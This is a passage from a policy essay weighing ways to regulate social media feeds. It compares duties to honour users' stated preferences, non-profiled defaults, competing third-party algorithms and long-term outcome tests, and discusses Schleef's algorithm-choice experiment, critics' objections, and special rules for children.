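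In a later policy paper, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) recommend that regulators look first at features that make life worse for people who stay away. For instance, TikTok hides comments from people without accounts, and X stops them from seeing full threads. They also suggest changing the default number and type of notifications. Some of them have a commercial interest in the subject because they founded Nomo, a company that encourages groups to take breaks from social media together. Their results give good reason to doubt that heavy use proves people benefit, but much weaker reason to favour stated-preference feeds, since a feed that followed users' stated preferences perfectly could still leave the trap in place.

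### A rule without an official list of good content

Many proposals to regulate feeds require officials to judge content. The Health Misinformation Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2021, would have had the health secretary define health misinformation. A law requiring feeds to serve users' own aims would need no such definition. If one user asked for opera and another for wrestling, the platform would have to serve both, whatever officials thought of either.

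A rule favouring stated preferences isn't entirely neutral, because it gives people's answers more authority than their clicks. This judgement about evidence is contestable, since the wording of a question can easily change the answer. But it is a much smaller judgement than deciding which posts are good for people, and platforms already make the same kind of judgement when they choose how much weight to give a comment when ranking posts.

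How far this argument holds depends on how the law is designed. A duty to honour requests would apply only when a user has asked for something, such as "no posts about dieting". A stated-preference default, like the one in the Better Feeds model bill, would apply to everyone until they chose another feed.

### Objections about adults

Critics can say that adults express their preferences well enough by using the app. On this view, someone who scrolls past the settings every day and watches boxing has made a choice, and a law favouring stated preferences would override it.

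This objection is weak against a duty to honour requests, because the user made the request and can withdraw it, but it is much stronger against a default. Under a default, a platform would have to rank most people's feeds by predicted survey answers, learned largely from other people. The boxing fan might see less boxing because people like him tend to say in surveys that it wasn't worth their time. He could switch back, but since he hadn't stated any wishes, supporters of the default couldn't say that it respected them.

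Other people want no settings at all. They open an app to be entertained and would resent a questionnaire. Neither rule requires one, because a duty to honour requests leaves silent users alone and a default can be based on predictions. But the less a platform asks, the more it has to guess. That strengthens the boxing fan's complaint, because a default set without asking anyone is hard to distinguish from the company's own theory of what people ought to say.

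Platforms could also comply with a duty by adding a menu that does almost nothing. Iorio complains that companies already make symbolic gestures, such as safety features that don't work or are off by default. Since few people use controls even when they work, a company could cite low use as proof that users are content.

Regulators can measure whether controls work instead of counting how many a company offers. Suppose 30 percent of the posts people see are about dieting before they ask for fewer diet posts. If the share is still 28 percent a month later, the control does very little, but if it has fallen to 4 percent, the control works. A law could require companies to publish such figures, though somebody would have to check that each company's software recognises diet posts, including those labelled "wellness".

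Even a control that works as described may serve some people better than others. A retired librarian with a free afternoon can write a careful description of the feed she wants, while a nurse between shifts types "funny stuff" and gets whatever feed the model produces from that. Follow-up questions and feeds built by other users reduce this difference but don't remove it. This seems a good reason to keep the default feed good even when users have a control, but not to deny the librarian hers, since her having it takes nothing away from the nurse.

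The hardest objection to answer is that following stated preferences may make feeds politically one-sided. In Milli and colleagues' simulation, a timeline built from users' answers removed mostly posts from the other political side. One reply is that adults are entitled to one-sided feeds, just as they are to partisan newspapers. But if such feeds make people more hostile, part of the harm falls on their political opponents, and the reader's consent doesn't settle whether that is acceptable.

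A law can at least avoid making the problem worse. In an experiment on Bluesky, more diverse feeds reduced exposure to toxic content, and people still enjoyed the platform (Northwestern, 2026). The experiment lasted two months, on a network whose users lean left, and had only modest effects on what people did. If the finding holds elsewhere, platforms can show people a wider range of posts with little loss of enjoyment. A duty to honour users' requests would still allow this, but a law that made platforms maximise only predicted survey answers might not.

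### The R Street Institute's objections

The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, opposes most regulation of feeds. Withrow and Weissmann (2025) explain why in *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms*. They write mainly about laws that restrict the use of data, create liability for recommendations or require disclosure, but their principles would also apply to a rule favouring stated preferences.

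One objection to regulation is that "regulating algorithms means regulating speech". On this view, ordering posts resembles a publisher's decision about what to feature, so any law about how algorithms sort content affects the platform owner's freedom of speech. In *The Case for Mandating Finer-Grained Control Over Social Media Algorithms* (2024), the law professor Robert Diab accepts that a law directly targeting the make-up of an algorithm would probably violate the First Amendment after *Moody*. But he argues that a law giving users a choice would infringe speech less, because the platform could still offer its own selection, and that the state's interest in autonomy and democracy should justify this lesser infringement. No court has settled the point. By Diab's reasoning, requiring platforms to honour users' requests is legally safer than imposing a default that replaces the company's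 ranking for everyone.

Withrow and Weissmann also warn that regulation can make services worse. The Filter Bubble Transparency Act, a 2021 Senate bill, would have required even small platforms to offer a version that used no data about the user except what the user had expressly provided for that purpose. They say this would have forced many services to present a version that was "useless by default", such as a hiking app that couldn't recommend nearby trails.

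That is a fair criticism of feeds without personal data, although the bill's exception would have let a hiker type in a location. If anything, it supports stated-preference rules. A platform that has to act on "easy trails near Leeds" must personalise, and it can still use clicks to work out which trails the hiker would call easy.

On markets, they point out that people dissatisfied with the large platforms have moved to Truth Social, Rumble, Mastodon, Bluesky and Threads, and that Bluesky lets users add software that filters posts to their taste. They concede that markets sometimes correct themselves "more slowly than we might prefer". The experiments with students suggest that this is partly because someone who leaves a platform on her own loses her contacts as well as her feed. Bursztyn and colleagues add that a company can increase demand for its product by making people who don't use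 it worse off, and competition doesn't obviously fix that.

Withrow and Weissmann's last principle is to "empower users, not bureaucrats", and they mention digital literacy lessons as an alternative to bans on features for minors. A duty to honour requests also gives users power, since companies would have to act when users press a button that may now do nothing. A regulator would still have to enforce the duty, and they would probably object to that. But a user who presses "show less" and sees no change can't fix the problem by understanding algorithms better.

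### Choosing another company's algorithm

Diab proposes that the law require platforms either to give users finer control over their feeds or to let them use algorithms supplied by others. His main concern is the power of platforms, and he argues that no private company should have enough control over public debate to sway elections. In his view, an option without profiling does little to reduce that control, because the platform still decides how the option works.

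The idea of separating the algorithm from the platform is older than social media. In 1997 Paul Resnick and Hal Varian imagined online shops and recommender systems as separate businesses, so a customer could take a favourite recommender from shop to shop. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and his co-authors revived the idea in 2020 under the name "middleware", meaning software from another company that sits between the platform and its users and selects what they see.

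Middleware protects users only if they can tell a good algorithm from a bad one. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested this in an online experiment with 284 Americans. Participants repeatedly chose from lists of ten lotteries, each with stated chances of paying $10, $5 or nothing. Schleef had first measured their attitude to risk by asking what sure sum they would accept in place of a coin toss for $10. One algorithm then ranked lotteries by how much that participant should value them. The other, which stood in for a self-interested platform, subtracted what the lottery would cost to pay out:

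Platform score = value to the participant − expected payout ÷ 10

The value runs from 0, for a certain $0, to 1, for a certain $10. A cautious participant might accept $2.50 in place of the coin toss. For this person, Schleef's formula gives a certain $5 a value of 0.71 and an even chance of $5 or $10 a value of 0.85. The second lottery can't pay less than the certain $5, so the user-serving algorithm ranks it first. The platform algorithm gives the certain $5 a score of 0.71 − 0.50 = 0.21 and the second lottery a score of 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10, so it recommends the certain $5.

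Participants used each algorithm for ten rounds. They knew the algorithms only as "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2", and nobody told them how either worked. They picked the top lottery 44.6 percent of the time with the user-serving algorithm and 21.3 percent of the time with the platform's, so they did notice that the platform's list was less helpful. The platform's algorithm still cost them about $0.70 in expected winnings per choice, on lotteries worth around $6. They took about 18 seconds per choice with both algorithms.

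Schleef then gave each participant $1 and an even chance of getting either algorithm for ten more rounds. They could change the odds at 2 cents per percentage point. Only one of those rounds could count for payment, so spending the whole dollar to be certain of the better algorithm would have earned them only about 35 cents in return. Anyone interested only in money should have spent nothing. On average, they spent 14 cents in favour of the user-serving algorithm.

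The amount each participant paid was almost unrelated to how much they benefited, even though the average looks encouraging. Participants' actual gains, the time they saved and the order in which they encountered the algorithms together explained about 3 percent of the variation in payments. Schleef concludes that giving consumers a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect them, though platforms might be able to charge for better recommendations.

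The experiment is weaker evidence against middleware than this suggests. A regulator would probably let people choose for free, and people can tell which of two algorithms is better without knowing how many cents it is worth to them. Real providers could also describe their services and collect reviews, and Schleef suggests studying how such information would change people's choices.

Lotteries are also an odd substitute for posts. Schleef defends them by comparing them to products that differ mainly in their spread of star ratings, and argues that real shopping would be harder. That comparison is reasonable for shopping, but posts, unlike these lotteries, can keep people up late enjoying something they wish they didn't, and friends may ask about them the next day. Each participant in the experiment also had a correct ranking of the lotteries, calculated from a single measure of their attitude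 to risk, but people with conflicting preferences about what they want to see have no such ranking for an algorithm to follow.

### One man who asks for less outrage

Suppose an adult called Martin tells his social media app that he wants "less outrage". He means it, but he still clicks on outrage when it appears. Four policies would treat him differently.

| Policy | What Martin has to do | What his clicks do | Whether he sees less outrage |
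|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to honour stated preferences | Make the request once | They can't cancel the request | Yes, if the platform understands what he means |
| Non-profiled default | Nothing | Nothing | It depends on whom he follows or what is popular |
| Choice among competing algorithms | Find a service and stay with it | It depends on the service | Yes, if he chooses well |
| Tests of long-term outcomes | Nothing | They count as they do now | Only if the results make the company change the feed |

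A duty to honour stated preferences addresses Martin's problem most directly, but it would need careful drafting. A company could argue that his clicks show he has changed his mind, so the law would have to say that only another statement can withdraw his request. It might require a reminder every few months in case he has forgotten the request. The platform would also have to interpret "outrage". If it hides every angry post, Martin may miss news of a hospital closure that he would have wanted to be angry about, so he needs a way to see and correct the interpretation.

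If Martin also has the higher-order wish that outrage didn't attract him, the duty would help him avoid outrage but wouldn't make it less tempting.

With a non-profiled default, the app would ignore both Martin's clicks and his request. A chronological feed could serve him better or worse, depending on whom he follows and how often they post. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Fixing the Feeds* (2025) warns that such feeds may increase people's exposure to abuse and untrustworthy items. Withrow and Weissmann cite a study in which people who switched to chronological feeds became more likely to click on partisan news.

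Competing algorithms could serve Martin well. He might find a service that specialises in calm news, and a company with no advertising to sell would have less reason to weaken his request. But he would have to find the service, judge it and resist switching back on a dull evening. Schleef's participants had only two algorithms to compare and still paid amounts unrelated to what they had gained. The people most likely to benefit are those who, like Martin, already know what is wrong with their feed.

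Tests of long-term outcomes would show whether a year of changes had left users better or worse off by their own account, but they wouldn't fulfil his request, and an average can hide bad results for users like him. Suppose 5 percent of users have asked for less outrage, and a new ranking cuts the share of them who call the feed worth their time from 60 to 40 percent. If the share among everyone else rises from 60 to 62 percent, the overall figure rises to 60.9 percent and the company reports an improvement. Separate results for people who have made requests would reveal the drop.

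For Martin, then, a duty to honour requests works best, with tests to check that the platform follows them. But his is the easy case, because he spoke up. The duty would not help someone with the same habits and regrets who never opens the settings. Tests might eventually improve that person's feed. A stated-preference default might improve it sooner, but it would mean guessing on behalf of people like the boxing fan.

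### Children

The case for leaving adults alone relies on their right to make their own choices, including poor ones. Children have a weaker claim to that right, and their capacity for reflective choice is still developing. Their clicks and their stated preferences therefore both deserve less deference than an adult's, though supporters of stated-preference rules mention the point about stated preferences less often.

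Suppose a 13-year-old types "how to lose weight fast" into her settings. If an adult had typed it, a platform that complied would be respecting his own decision. But a child's request doesn't justify filling her feed with extreme diets. A rule for children therefore needs limits that don't depend on what the child says, and some adult has to set them. This means the promise to impose no official view of good content can't be fully kept for children.

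Menus are also less useful to children. Hales and Hawkins (2026), in *Personalization and Youth Online*, note that the mental effort of managing preferences may be a barrier for young people, and that the choices they make when opening an account may no longer match their interests later. They add that filters chosen by users can limit what young people see, including health information and material that helps them work out who they are.

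For these reasons, the default matters more for children than the controls do. The Knight-Georgetown Institute accepted in 2025 that a choice of feeds may not protect minors enough at their stage of development, and proposed that minors' default feed should support long-term value. Iorio wants the law to prohibit behavioural profiling that aims to maximise children's time online. EPIC's model bill would apply its protections to everybody by default, so people would have to show their age only to turn on a restricted feature. Adults could then start using a service without an age check, but their default would be one designed for children.

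Removing personalisation altogether has drawbacks too. Hales and Hawkins point out that a platform needs to know something about its users to keep unsuitable material away from young users. New York and California rely on parental consent, and so on parents using it in the child's interest. But a gay teenager with hostile parents may have good reason to want a feed that responds to a request the parents never see.

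A sensible rule for children could let platforms act on their requests within limits. If a 14-year-old asks for more baking or fewer diet posts, a platform can safely comply, and requiring a parent's permission to see fewer diet posts seems perverse. But the ban on using her late-night clicks to keep her scrolling should apply whether or not she has asked for it. The best evidence that young people feel trapped by these apps comes from college students aged 18 and over, so it can't show how trapped people feel at 14, when being left out may matter even more.
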